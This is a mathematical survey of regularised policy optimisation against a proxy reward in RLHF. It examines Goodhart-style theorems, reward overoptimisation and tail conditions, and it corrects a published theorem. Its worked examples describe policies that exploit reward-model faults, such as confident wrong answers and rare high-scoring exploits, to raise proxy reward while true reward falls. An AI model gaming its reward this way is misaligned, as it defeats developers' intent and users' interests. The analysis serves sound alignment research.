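# Asymptotic and non-asymptotic guarantees for regularised policy optimisation against a proxy reward

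## What is being optimised, and what goes to a limit?

Regularised policy optimisation changes a system's behaviour to raise a numerical score, while a penalty limits how far the behaviour drifts from its starting point. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model trained on ordinary text into an assistant. The score is almost always an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. Several theorems describe what happens to the quantity they care about as the penalty goes to zero, or as optimisation grows without bound. An actual training run has one penalty strength, a finite amount of data and an optimiser that stops. Whether such a theorem is relevant to the run depends on what the run optimises and which quantity goes to a limit in the theorem.

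### The parts of the problem

A policy assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, an action is a whole response y to a prompt, and π(y) is the probability of that response. The base policy, π0, is the model before optimisation. To score responses, developers usually collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. Its output is the proxy reward U, the only reward available during training. The true reward V is what the developers want to measure, such as how much a response helps the user. The error X is the difference between the two, so U = V + X.

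Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples of large errors: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through accidents of the reward model's training. He distinguishes the resulting overoptimisation, in which true reward falls while proxy reward still rises, from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it was meant to learn. An overoptimised policy does improve at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of true reward.

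In an invented example, a user asks why a program crashes, and the base policy gives one of three answers. With probability 0.5 it is evasive (U = 0, V = 0). With probability 0.49 it finds the fault (U = 1, V = 1). With probability 0.01 it gives a long, confident and wrong diagnosis, which the reward model scores highest (U = 2, V = 0, so X = 2). Under the base policy, the mean proxy reward is 0.51 and the mean true reward is 0.49.

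The penalty needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the KL divergence from the base policy:

KL(π‖π0) = average under π of log(π(y)/π0(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Making a one-in-a-million response certain requires a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats. Making the same response appear one time in a hundred requires only about 0.08 nats, because the large log-ratio is then weighted by 0.01 in the average. For a language model, the KL of a whole response is the sum of the expected KL at each token, so small changes can add up to a large total over a long response.

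### The objective and its exact optimum

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the standard objective as

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where β > 0 is the regularisation strength. Large β holds the policy close to the base. Some papers put 1/β where this formula has β, which reverses the direction of every limit.

The best policy has an explicit form. Let E0 denote an average under the base policy, let Z = E0[exp(U/β)], and define the tilted policy

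π_β(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β·log(π_β(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Average this under any policy π, subtract β·KL(π‖π0), and the terms in π0 cancel:

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β, so the tilted policy is the unique maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof, explicitly assuming that Z is finite.

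The identity also implies that a policy π falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β·KL(π‖π_β), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses to measure regret. At β = 0.1, a run that ends 3 nats away from the tilted policy loses only 0.3 units of objective. The smaller β is, the further a policy can be from π_β while still achieving a near-optimal objective value. This matters because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the common algorithms (PPO with a KL penalty, GRPO) optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective.

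For the three answers the tilt gives the following.

| β | Evasive | Correct | Assured but wrong | Mean U | Mean V | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.47 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 4.58 |

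The proxy reward climbs all the way down the table. The true reward rises, turns, and ends at nothing.

All of this requires Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, states the condition as E0[exp(U/β)] < ∞ and points out that it holds whenever the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. If the condition fails, the objective has no maximum, because tilting by the reward capped at a level M gives a policy whose objective is at least β·log E0[exp(min(U, M)/β)], which grows without limit as M does.

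### How fast the proxy reward rises

One function carries all the information about the proxy side of the problem. Let

K(λ) = log E0[exp(λU)], with λ = 1/β.

Differentiating gives K'(λ) = E0[U·exp(λU)] / E0[exp(λU)], which is the mean proxy reward under π_β. And since log(π_β/π0) = λU − K(λ), averaging under π_β gives

KL(π_β‖π0) = λK'(λ) − K(λ).

Dymetman derives both formulas; the derivative requires λ to lie inside the range where K is finite. The formulas can be checked against the table. At β = 0.5, λ is 2, K(2) = log 4.667 = 1.54 and K'(2) = 1.01, so the KL is 2.02 − 1.54 = 0.48.

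The second derivative K''(λ) is the variance of U under the tilted policy, so it cannot be negative. Lowering β therefore never lowers the mean proxy reward or the KL. The tilted policy also has the highest mean proxy reward of any policy with the same KL or less. Optimising under a KL budget, a fixed cap in place of a penalty, therefore leads to the same family of tilted policies, with the cap indirectly fixing β. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) presents both versions of the problem. The distinction is less sharp in practice, since many implementations adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target.

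K depends only on U. The mean true reward under the tilted policy is E0[V·exp(U/β)] / E0[exp(U/β)], which depends on how V and U vary together, and the scores alone do not determine that.

The normal distribution is the easiest case to work. If U has mean m and standard deviation s under the base policy, then K(λ) = mλ + s²λ²/2. The mean under the tilt is m + s²/β, and the KL is s²/(2β²). Eliminating β,

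proxy gain = s·√(2·KL).

Four times the KL buys twice the gain. With s = 1, β = 1 gives a gain of 1 for half a nat, and β = 0.1 gives a gain of 10 for 50 nats. (For rewards with tails no heavier than normal, the same expression is a ceiling on the gain of any policy whatever, tilted or not.)

### Tails

How K behaves at large λ depends on how often the base policy produces extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, exp(tx)·P(U > x) grows without bound as x grows. Their example is a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where doubling a large x divides P(U > x) by about eight. For a heavy-tailed reward, E0[exp(U/β)] is infinite at every β, so the tilted policy never exists.

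An exponential distribution is light-tailed, but its tail is not light enough to let β go to zero. If P(U > x) = exp(−x/b), then Z is finite only for β > b, and the mean proxy reward under the tilted policy is bβ/(β − b). With b = 1, this mean is 2 at β = 2, 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01, and the tilted policy does not exist for β ≤ 1.

Mroueh defines a reward as sub-Gaussian with constant σ when K(λ) − λ·E0[U] ≤ σ²λ²/2 for all λ, which makes K finite everywhere. A pass/fail score of 0 or 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, whatever the pass rate. The word "subexponential" has conflicting meanings in this literature. Kwa and colleagues use it for a class slightly narrower than the heavy-tailed distributions, while Mroueh uses "sub-exponential" for tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential.

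All of this is awkward to apply to language models, because a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues concede this in a footnote and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Mroueh argues that boundedness is unrealistic, because the usual reward model ends in a linear layer that does not cap its output. Both points seem right. A fixed reward model does have a maximum, but it is taken over more than 10^2000 token sequences by Kwa and colleagues' count, and knowing that it exists is of little use without knowing its size.

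### Selection without training

Best-of-n optimises the same proxy without changing any weights. It draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest U. It needs no β, and it works even where the tilted policy does not exist. Mroueh proves, under mild conditions on the reward, that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and it reaches 10 nats at about n = 60,000. Several earlier papers treated the formula as an equality, which holds if the reward has a continuous distribution and no two responses share a score.

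In the three-answer case, best-of-4 picks the correct answer with probability 0.90, at a KL of 0.47 nats and a mean proxy reward of 0.98. The tilted policy at β = 0.5 has almost the same KL and slightly more proxy reward, but its mean true reward is 0.78. Policies with similar KL and proxy reward can therefore differ in true reward, so a theorem about one way of optimising the proxy does not automatically apply to another.

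### What can go to a limit

Theorems in this area send at least seven different quantities to a limit.

- β to 0. The penalty fades, and the tilted policy (where it exists) moves towards the responses with the highest proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove their favourable result here, for light-tailed error independent of the true reward.
- KL to 0. Their unfavourable result belongs to this limit: with heavy tails, proxy reward can grow without bound while the KL vanishes, and true reward may end no better than the base policy's (catastrophic Goodhart).
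- A selection threshold t to infinity. Here one conditions on U ≥ t and asks what V does as t rises.
- n to infinity in best-of-n.
- The length of the response, in models where reward and KL build up token by token.
- The amount of preference data behind the reward model.
- The number of training steps, which at best brings the policy to the optimum of whatever the algorithm really optimises.

The first two, β and the KL, are easy to confuse. For a well-behaved reward, the KL rises as β falls, and it goes to zero as β goes to infinity.

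When two quantities go to a limit together, the result can depend on their relative rates. Suppose that across responses the error is normal and independent of the true reward, with variance c²/N after N human comparisons. By the normal case above, tilting raises the mean error by c²/(Nβ). This increase vanishes if N grows at fixed β, grows without bound if β shrinks at fixed N, and stays constant if β shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A run with 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.01 has an increase of c²/100, and it belongs to sequences of all three kinds. *Which infinite sequence?* (2023), a short note on statistics, makes the general point for studies with two sample sizes that there is only one data set, and that assuming a limiting ratio means choosing an infinite sequence in which to place it. The note finds the choice harmless in many cases, but warns that more argument is needed if the ratio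 could affect the mean, which it does in this example.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Under an asymptotic guarantee, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is some β0 > 0 such that, whenever β < β0, the mean true reward is within ε of its limit. The guarantee does not give the value of β0. A non-asymptotic guarantee gives a numerical bound on the loss of true reward for a given β and number of comparisons, perhaps with probability at least 95 per cent. In the three-answer case, the limit of the true reward is 0, and for a tolerance of 0.1 the threshold β0 is about 0.16. If the wrong answer had a base probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the limit would be the same but β0 would be about 0.065. A limit theorem covers both cases without giving either threshold. A statement that the loss is "of order β", with an unspecified constant, also gives no numerical bound.

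Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes Lucien Le Cam's remark that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer's example is an estimator that returns 42 for every sample size below 10^10 and the standard estimate thereafter, so it has the same asymptotic properties as the standard estimator. He still finds that limits often describe real data well, and he treats them as heuristics to check by simulation on the case at hand.

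Le Cam fell back on limits because the explicit bounds he could obtain were often too crude to use. The same problem arises with best-of-n. Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-n and the tilted policy at a matching KL budget converge as n goes to infinity, and Mroueh replaces this limit with an inequality for finite n and a bounded reward. If the reward is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, the base policy passes one time in ten, and n = 5, the inequality bounds the KL between the two policies at about 130 nats, while direct calculation gives 0.56 nats.

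## What do the limit theorems prove?

Kwa and colleagues state six theorems about true reward under heavy optimisation. Theorems 1 to 4 concern policies under a KL penalty, while Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a cut-off on the proxy reward. They conclude that the tail of the error determines the outcome. The unfavourable result, for heavy tails, is correct, but it proves less about training than that conclusion suggests. The favourable result, for light tails, is false as printed. A short repair corrects it and gives a formula for every β as well as a limit.

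### Heavy tails: a large gain for almost no KL

By Theorem 1, if the reward's distribution under the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for every target M and every ε > 0 there is a policy with mean reward above M and KL divergence below ε. The proof constructs this policy and begins by shifting the reward so that its base mean is 0, then choosing a desired gain c and a threshold t larger than c.

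1. Multiply the probabilities of all responses with U > t by a common factor, so that together they have probability c/t.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all other responses by a common factor, so that together they have probability 1 − c/t.
3. Compute the mean. Responses above t have an average reward greater than t, so they contribute more than (c/t)·t = c. The others contribute an amount that goes to 0 as t grows, because the base mean is 0. In the limit the mean is therefore at least c.
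4. Compute the KL. The ratio of new to old probabilities is constant within each group, so

KL = (1 − c/t)·log[(1 − c/t)/P0(U ≤ t)] + (c/t)·log[(c/t)/P0(U > t)].

The part of the KL from responses below t goes to 0 as t grows. The part from responses above t is at most (c/t)·log[1/P0(U > t)]. Because the tail is heavy, for every a > 0, P0(U > t) exceeds exp(−at) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than at, so this part is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL goes to 0.

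For the Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the construction gives these values:

| c | t | P(U > t), base | P(U > t), new | Mean U | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.1 × 10^−6 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^−12 | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^−12 | 0.001 | 15 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10^−18 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.00029 |

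The mean is 1.5c because the average reward beyond a large t is about 1.5t for this distribution. (A figure caption in the paper incorrectly gives the limit as 1 for c = 1, but this doesn't affect the theorem.) If c increases slowly with t, the mean goes to infinity while the KL still goes to zero.

This is not possible with lighter tails. Under the same construction, the KL divergence approaches c nats for an exponential distribution with rate 1 and grows like ct/2 for a standard normal distribution.

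Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished response. One can therefore reweight whole responses by a factor that depends only on their reward, and the KL between the reweighted and original distributions over responses equals the KL between the corresponding distributions of reward. A model could in principle follow the reweighted distribution as a policy by sampling each next token from its conditional distribution given the text so far.

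What happens to the true reward follows from Theorem 2. If V is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence keeps its mean bounded above, and as the KL goes to 0 any gain over the base policy goes to 0 too. Kwa and colleagues argue this through Lagrange multipliers and continuity. The identity for the penalised objective gives a more explicit version, because it holds for any reward, including V. For every policy π and every β at which the average on the right is finite,

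E_π[V] ≤ β·log E0[exp(V/β)] + β·KL(π‖π0).

Here β can be chosen freely and need not equal the value used in training. As β grows, the first term on the right approaches the base mean of V, so we can choose β large enough to bring that term within any given tolerance of that mean, then make the KL small enough that the second term is negligible.

Together the results give Corollary 1, which states that if the true reward is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL goes to 0 and whose proxy reward goes to infinity, while their true reward approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. The argument does not require V and X to be independent. It also gives no lower bound on the true reward, which may end well below the base policy's if V has a heavy lower tail.

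### A limit in t, with β left free

The construction takes the threshold t to infinity. It does not follow optimal policies as β goes to 0, because a heavy-tailed proxy reward leaves the objective without a maximum at every β. For any β and any number c, the construction can make the objective approach at least c. A larger β does not restore a maximum or single out this family among all those whose objective grows without limit. Strong regularisation therefore need not produce the policies in Corollary 1, though the corollary describes them as regularised severely enough for their KL to approach zero.

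Other families are easy to construct. Take any policy π′ at a finite KL from the base policy, for instance one with an excellent true reward. With probability 1 − c/t draw a response from π′, and with probability c/t draw one from the base policy's responses above t. The KL of this mixture is at most

(1 − c/t)·KL(π′‖π0) + (c/t)·log[1/P0(U > t)],

which tends to KL(π′‖π0). The mean proxy reward ends at least c above that of π′. So this family also sends the objective to infinity as c rises, but its true reward ends at the level of π′, provided that the mean true reward of the extreme responses grows more slowly than t. An arbitrarily high objective is therefore compatible with a true reward that is good, bad or unchanged.

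Kwa and colleagues concede most of this in their discussion. They say that the low-KL policies are one family of high-performing policies among others, and that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. The KL could go to 0 and produce catastrophic Goodhart, but they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL both go to infinity, in which case the true reward might too. An optimiser would also have to find the extreme responses, which the base policy produces about once in 10^18 draws in the last row of the table.

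The paper does identify an objective that forces the collapse. Suppose that training maximises σ(E_π[U]) − KL(π‖π0), where σ is an increasing bounded function such as a sigmoid. (The paper prints a plus sign before the KL, but the argument needs a minus.) The reward term can then get arbitrarily close to its ceiling with almost no KL, so every near-optimal policy must have a KL near 0. By Theorem 2, the true reward of such a policy can't be noticeably higher than the base policy's. For a fixed KL cap, the paper predicts a similar outcome based on a toy model, not a proof.

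### Light tails: Theorem 4 as printed

In the November 2024 version of the paper, Theorem 4 applies when U = X + V, X and V are both light-tailed, V is unbounded, and U has a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, the mean true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to 0.

This is false without a further condition. Let the true reward V be standard normal under the base policy, and let the error be X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, V is unbounded, and the proxy reward U = X + V = −V is continuous. The tilted policy weights each response by exp(−V/β), which shifts the mean of V from 0 to −1/β. At β = 0.1, the mean proxy reward has risen by 10 and the mean true reward has fallen by 10. As β goes to 0, the mean true reward goes to minus infinity.

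The missing condition is that V and X are independent. The heading above the theorem mentions it, and the paper's discussion of limitations lists Theorem 4 among the results that need it, so the omission looks like an oversight in the statement. The proof has a more serious problem. It splits responses at the median c of the proxy reward under the optimal policy and arrives at

E[V] ≥ ½·E[V | U < c] + ½·E[V].

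The proof then lets β go to 0 and replaces the last term with infinity, but that term is the mean true reward, whose growth it is meant to prove. Rearranged, the inequality means only that the average true reward over all responses is at least the average over the lower-scoring half. This is plausible under independence, but it doesn't imply that true reward grows.

The tilted policy may also fail to exist, even when V and X are independent. If both are exponential with rate 1, they are light-tailed, but the tilted policy exists only for β > 1, as with a single exponential reward. The limit in the theorem is then a limit of policies that do not exist. The mean true reward does go to infinity, but it does so as β falls to 1.

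### The repair

Suppose that V and X are independent under the base policy. Since exp(U/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), tilting by U tilts V and X separately. They remain independent under π_β, and the factor for X cancels from the mean of V:

E_{π_β}[V] = E0[V·exp(V/β)] / E0[exp(V/β)] = K_V'(1/β),

where K_V(λ) = log E0[exp(λV)]. At a given β, the policy has exactly the mean true reward that it would have had if training had used V itself.

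It remains to show that K_V' grows without bound. Take any level a that V sometimes exceeds. Then E0[exp(λV)] is at least exp(λa)·P0(V > a). The function K_V is convex and equals 0 at λ = 0, so its slope at λ is at least K_V(λ)/λ. With λ = 1/β this gives

E_{π_β}[V] ≥ a − β·log[1/P0(V > a)].

As β goes to 0, the right-hand side goes to a, which can be arbitrarily large if V is unbounded above. This proves a corrected version of Theorem 4, which does not require U to be continuous. If V and X are independent under the base policy, E0[exp(λV)] and E0[exp(λX)] are finite for every λ > 0, and V is unbounded above, then the mean true reward under π_β goes to infinity as β goes to 0.

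The inequality also holds at each fixed β, so it is a small non-asymptotic guarantee. If one base response in a thousand has a true reward above 3, then at β = 0.1 the mean true reward is at least 3 − 0.1·log(1,000), or about 2.3. The guarantee assumes exact independence and an exact optimum.

The KL of the tilted policy from the base is the sum of a part for V and a part for X. At the same β, a noisier proxy therefore still moves the policy further from the base, without adding any true reward.

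Like K', K_V' never falls as β is lowered. Under independence, then, lowering β never lowers the true reward, so the exact optimum cannot overoptimise. The three-answer example did overoptimise, but its error and true reward are not independent, because the only error is on an answer with no true reward. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models that appeared light-tailed, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed true reward falling as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward explains the discrepancy, though they allow that a stronger search might have found heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavier-tailed errors.

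### Selecting by a threshold

Theorems 5 and 6 model optimisation differently, by conditioning the base policy on U ≥ t. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. The KL divergence of the conditioned policy from the base policy is log[1/P0(U ≥ t)], so it grows without bound as t rises, however heavy or light the tails are. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent.

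Theorem 5 shows that when the error X is heavy-tailed, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to the base mean of V as t grows. It assumes that V has a finite mean and that X is subexponential in the paper's sense, meaning that for large x, the sum of two independent copies of X is about twice as likely to exceed x as one copy is. It also assumes that the tail of V is much lighter than that of X, so that t^p·P0(V > t)/P0(X > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1.

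The result depends on how much a higher true reward raises a response's chance of passing the threshold. A response with true reward v passes with probability P0(X ≥ t − v). If the tail of X falls like x^−3, a response with v = 2 is almost twice as likely to pass as one with v = 0 when t = 10, but only about 6 per cent more likely when t = 100. As t rises, this advantage vanishes, and the responses that pass have nearly the same distribution of true reward as the base policy. With standard normal error, by contrast, the response with v = 2 is about 80 million times more likely to pass at t = 10.

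The proof must show that other parts of the distribution of V do not change this. It uses a slowly growing function h(t) to divide the possible values of V into four ranges.

- Below −h(t), V has too little probability to affect the mean.
- Between −h(t) and h(t), the tail of X is so flat that conditioning barely changes the distribution of V.
- Between h(t) and t − h(t), passing requires both V and X to be fairly large. For subexponential X this is much rarer than one very large X.
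- Above t − h(t), V nearly passes the threshold unaided. Such responses add about t each to the average, which is why the tail of V must be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t.

Theorem 6 covers error with a very light tail, for which P0(X > t + 1)/P0(X > t) goes to 0. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | U > t] goes to infinity. Its proof is sound and short. For any level a, compare responses with V < a to responses with V > a + 1. After conditioning, the ratio of their probabilities is at most

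[P0(X > t − a)/P0(X > t − a − 1)] / P0(V > a + 1),

which goes to 0. Independence also keeps the average of V among the poorer responses from sinking as t rises, since a higher V always makes passing more likely. The mean therefore ends above a, for every a. The theorem allows V itself to be heavy-tailed.

Exponential error falls between the two theorems because the ratio stays at a constant below 1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out this case for a true reward uniform between 0 and 1. Once t is past a certain point, a response with true reward v passes with probability proportional to exp(λv), where λ is the rate of the error. The true rewards of the selected responses then follow the distribution of V exponentially tilted by λ, so raising t further does not change their mean. The mean levels off at 0.58 for λ = 1 and at 0.90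 for λ = 10, compared with 0.5 under the base policy.

Kwa and colleagues checked the threshold results in synthetic best-of-n experiments, with n up to 65,536 and the standard deviation of true reward V set to twice that of the error X in all but one setting. With normal error, the true reward of the selected sample rose throughout. With log-normal or Student t error, it rose and then declined. The decline began at an n of about 100 or 1,000 in five of the six cases. In the sixth, which combined the lightest of these error tails with a fairly heavy-tailed V, it began only near the end of the range. With Lévy-distributed error, which has infinite variance, selection never raised true reward noticeably. The limit theorems describe where these curves end up, but not the initial rise.

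### Correlation among the best-scoring responses

El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead study the correlation between U and V within the fraction α of responses with the highest proxy reward, as α goes to 0. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation approaches zero, which makes further selection useless, and a strong one if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. All their main cases assume independence.

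With normal true reward and normal error, the correlation goes to zero, but only like 1/√(log(1/α)), and the mean of V keeps rising. Their case of uniform true reward with power-law error shows how harm arises. If the density of the error falls like x^−k, then among responses with true reward v that pass a high threshold m, the mean proxy reward is

m + (m − v)/(k − 2).

This decreases in v because a response with a low true reward needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law the expected excess grows with the minimum error. In their plotted example, the true reward climbs, falls sharply, and then returns to the value it had before optimisation, which agrees with Theorem 5. The correlation also returns to zero from below.

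When both V and X have power-law tails, the correlation depends on which tail is heavier. If V's is heavier, the correlation tends to 1, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the responses it scores highest. If X's is heavier, the correlation turns negative, although in the paper's example this happens only when α is near 2^−22, or about one response in four million.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the threshold model but change the vocabulary. They define four outcomes, mainly by what happens to V:

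| Outcome | Mean V as the threshold rises | Correlation of U and V above it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | goes to its maximum | stays positive | independent power laws, heavier tail on V |
| Benign | goes to its maximum | goes to 0 | independent normals |
| Weak | stays below some level short of its maximum | any | uniform V, exponential error |
| Strong | goes to its minimum | any | heavy-tailed error that is largest when V is low |

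A uniform true reward with power-law error is thus "strong" in the 2024 sense, because the correlation turns negative, but "weak" in the 2025 sense, because V ends at its base mean rather than its minimum. Catastrophic Goodhart under Theorem 5 is also weak in the 2025 sense. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also from 2025, keeps the correlation-based definition, so its summary of the regimes does not match this table.

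### When the error depends on the true reward

The threshold model had appeared earlier in a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, where a reviewer called the independence of V and X implausible. The reviewer argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Kwa and colleagues accept that V and X do not seem to be independent in practice, and they warn that intuitive ways of weakening the assumption make the theorems false.

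In their example, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, so the proxy U is unbiased. They state that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to 0 as t grows, but it tends to 1. A very high score almost always comes from a response with V between −1 and 1. Among these responses, one with V = 1 needs a smaller error to reach t than one with V = 0, and this advantage grows with t. Their point still holds, because E[V | U ≥ t] does not go to infinity.

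If the noisy responses are instead those with V between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is worse than the base policy. The tilted policy's mean true reward is 0.72 at β = 1 and −0.60 at β = 0.5, and it also tends to −1 as β goes to 0. Light tails and an unbiased proxy together are therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation, or even to keep true reward from falling below its base level.

Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a milder conclusion for jointly normal V and X. They show that, for large m,

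E[V | U > m] ≈ m·(Var V + Cov(V, X))/(Var V + Var X + 2·Cov(V, X)),

and conclude that true reward goes to infinity if Var V > Var X. The fraction is simply Cov(U, V)/Var U, so what matters is whether the proxy correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Their variance condition guarantees this but is stricter than necessary. With X = −2V the condition fails and the fraction is −1. With independent error of four times the variance of V the condition fails too, yet the fraction is 1/5 and true reward still grows. For the tilted policy the mean of V shifts by Cov(U, V)/β, so the same sign decides the outcome under a KL penalty.

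They summarise this as showing that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. That is true when the variables are jointly normal and the covariance between U and V is positive. In the noisy-band examples the covariance is also positive, because the error averages zero at every V, but the true reward still does not grow. The variables in those examples are not jointly normal, and we cannot tell from a covariance over typical responses which responses have the largest errors.

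With heavy-tailed error, dependence can drive true reward to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi let V be exponential with mean 1, and let the error exceed x with probability exp(−V·[(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]) for x above a scale η. Low true reward therefore makes a large error more likely. Averaged over V, the error has an ordinary power-law tail, (η/x)^(b−1). For a high threshold m nearly all of the score comes from X, and conditioning on it leaves V approximately exponential with mean

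E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

So true reward falls as m^−(b−1), which is faster when the error has a lighter tail (larger b). This reverses the usual pattern for independent errors, in which heavier tails are worse.

The formula describes the limit of large m, and direct calculation shows that it can be far off at moderate m. With η = 1 and b = 3, one response in 400 passes m = 20, and the responses that pass have a mean true reward of about 0.0025, as the formula predicts. At m = 10, which about one response in 100 passes, the formula gives 0.01 but the actual mean is about 0.14. Roughly one in eighty of the responses that pass does so because V itself is large, and these few account for most of the average.

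El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the true reward V has no minimum, because −V is exponential. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every V, but its power-law tail is heavier when V is lower. As selection tightens, the mean of V goes slowly to minus infinity. Balancing the rarity of very low V against its heavier error tail suggests that the mean falls only about as fast as −√(log m), so even a threshold a million times the scale of the error gives a mean of around −3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that their analysis is mostly asymptotic, and ask for a theory that covers finite selection.

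Corollary 1 holds without independence, and anyone who knows the joint distribution of V and X under the base policy can compute the true reward of the tilted policy at any β where it exists. One commenter in the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* therefore went too far in concluding that without independence one can predict effectively nothing. But in that case one cannot infer the outcome from the two tails separately.

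Independence is also hard to maintain as an idealisation when the reward model's output has an upper limit. The error is U − V, so if U is capped, the error can be very large only where the true reward is very negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a related observation about proxies without long upper tails, and suggest that the harm from optimising them may depend mostly on whether the true reward has a heavier tail on its good side or its bad side. They call this speculative because none of their theorems for independent errors applies.

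## What does a limit say about one fixed regularisation strength?

A developer who trains at β = 0.1 may want to know which of these limits describes the run. No limit does so on its own, for a reason that has nothing to do with tails or independence:

1. A limit theorem gives the value L that the tilted policy's mean true reward approaches, but not the threshold β0 below which it is close to L.
2. The run has one β. Unless the developer knows that it lies below β0, L implies nothing about the run's true reward.
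3. Applying the theorem therefore takes a further premise: either a rate of approach with explicit constants, or a reason to think that the true reward moves steadily towards L.

A limit of L as β goes to 0 is compatible with practically any true reward at any one β, even for exact optima and bounded rewards, and even though the tilted policy changes smoothly with β. For any β and any two numbers a and L, suppose a common response has proxy reward U = 0 and true reward V = a, and a rare one has U = 1, V = L and base probability e^−k. Under the tilt, the odds of the rare response are about e^(1/β − k). If k is large enough, these odds are negligible at the chosen β, and the mean true reward is close to a. With k fixed, the odds go to infinity as β goes to 0, and the mean true reward goes to L.

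As for steadiness, write λ = 1/β and differentiate the mean true reward of the tilted policy:

d/dλ E_{π_β}[V] = Cov_{π_β}(U, V).

The covariance on the right is taken under the current policy. If it is non-negative at every policy from the base policy to the one at the run's β, the true reward has not fallen below its base value. Independence of V and X guarantees a non-negative covariance throughout, which is why the repaired Theorem 4 includes a statement about every β. A positive covariance under the base policy alone is not enough, as the noisy-band examples showed.

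### A rare exploit

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. Ordinary responses have a base probability of about 0.99 and U = V = 0. Good responses have probability 0.01 and U = V = 1. Exploits, which score highly because of a fault in the reward model, have probability e^−30, or about one in 10^13, with U = 2 and V = −10. The exact optima are as follows.

| β | Good | Exploit | Mean U | Mean V | KL (nats) |
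|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 8 × 10^−10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 2 × 10^−7 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.0045 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.597 | 0.403 | 1.40 | −3.4 | 14.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.00 | −10.0 | 30.0 |

As β goes to 0 the mean true reward goes to −10. That limit describes the policy at β = 0.03 almost perfectly, and at β = 0.1 it is wrong by 11 units. In between, the true reward peaks at 0.9998 near β = 0.072 and is back at zero near β = 0.043. Under the base policy U and V are almost perfectly correlated, so a sample of typical responses would give no hint of the fall. (Whether training would ever find a response this rare is a separate matter, since the table assumes an exact optimiser.)

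The error can also go the other way. Suppose the response with U = 1 has a true reward of −1 and the very rare one has a true reward of 10. The limit is then excellent, but the policy at β = 0.1 has a mean true reward of about −1, so a developer who relied on the limit would train a policy worse than the base.

### Where the crossover falls

For any two responses a and b, the tilt gives

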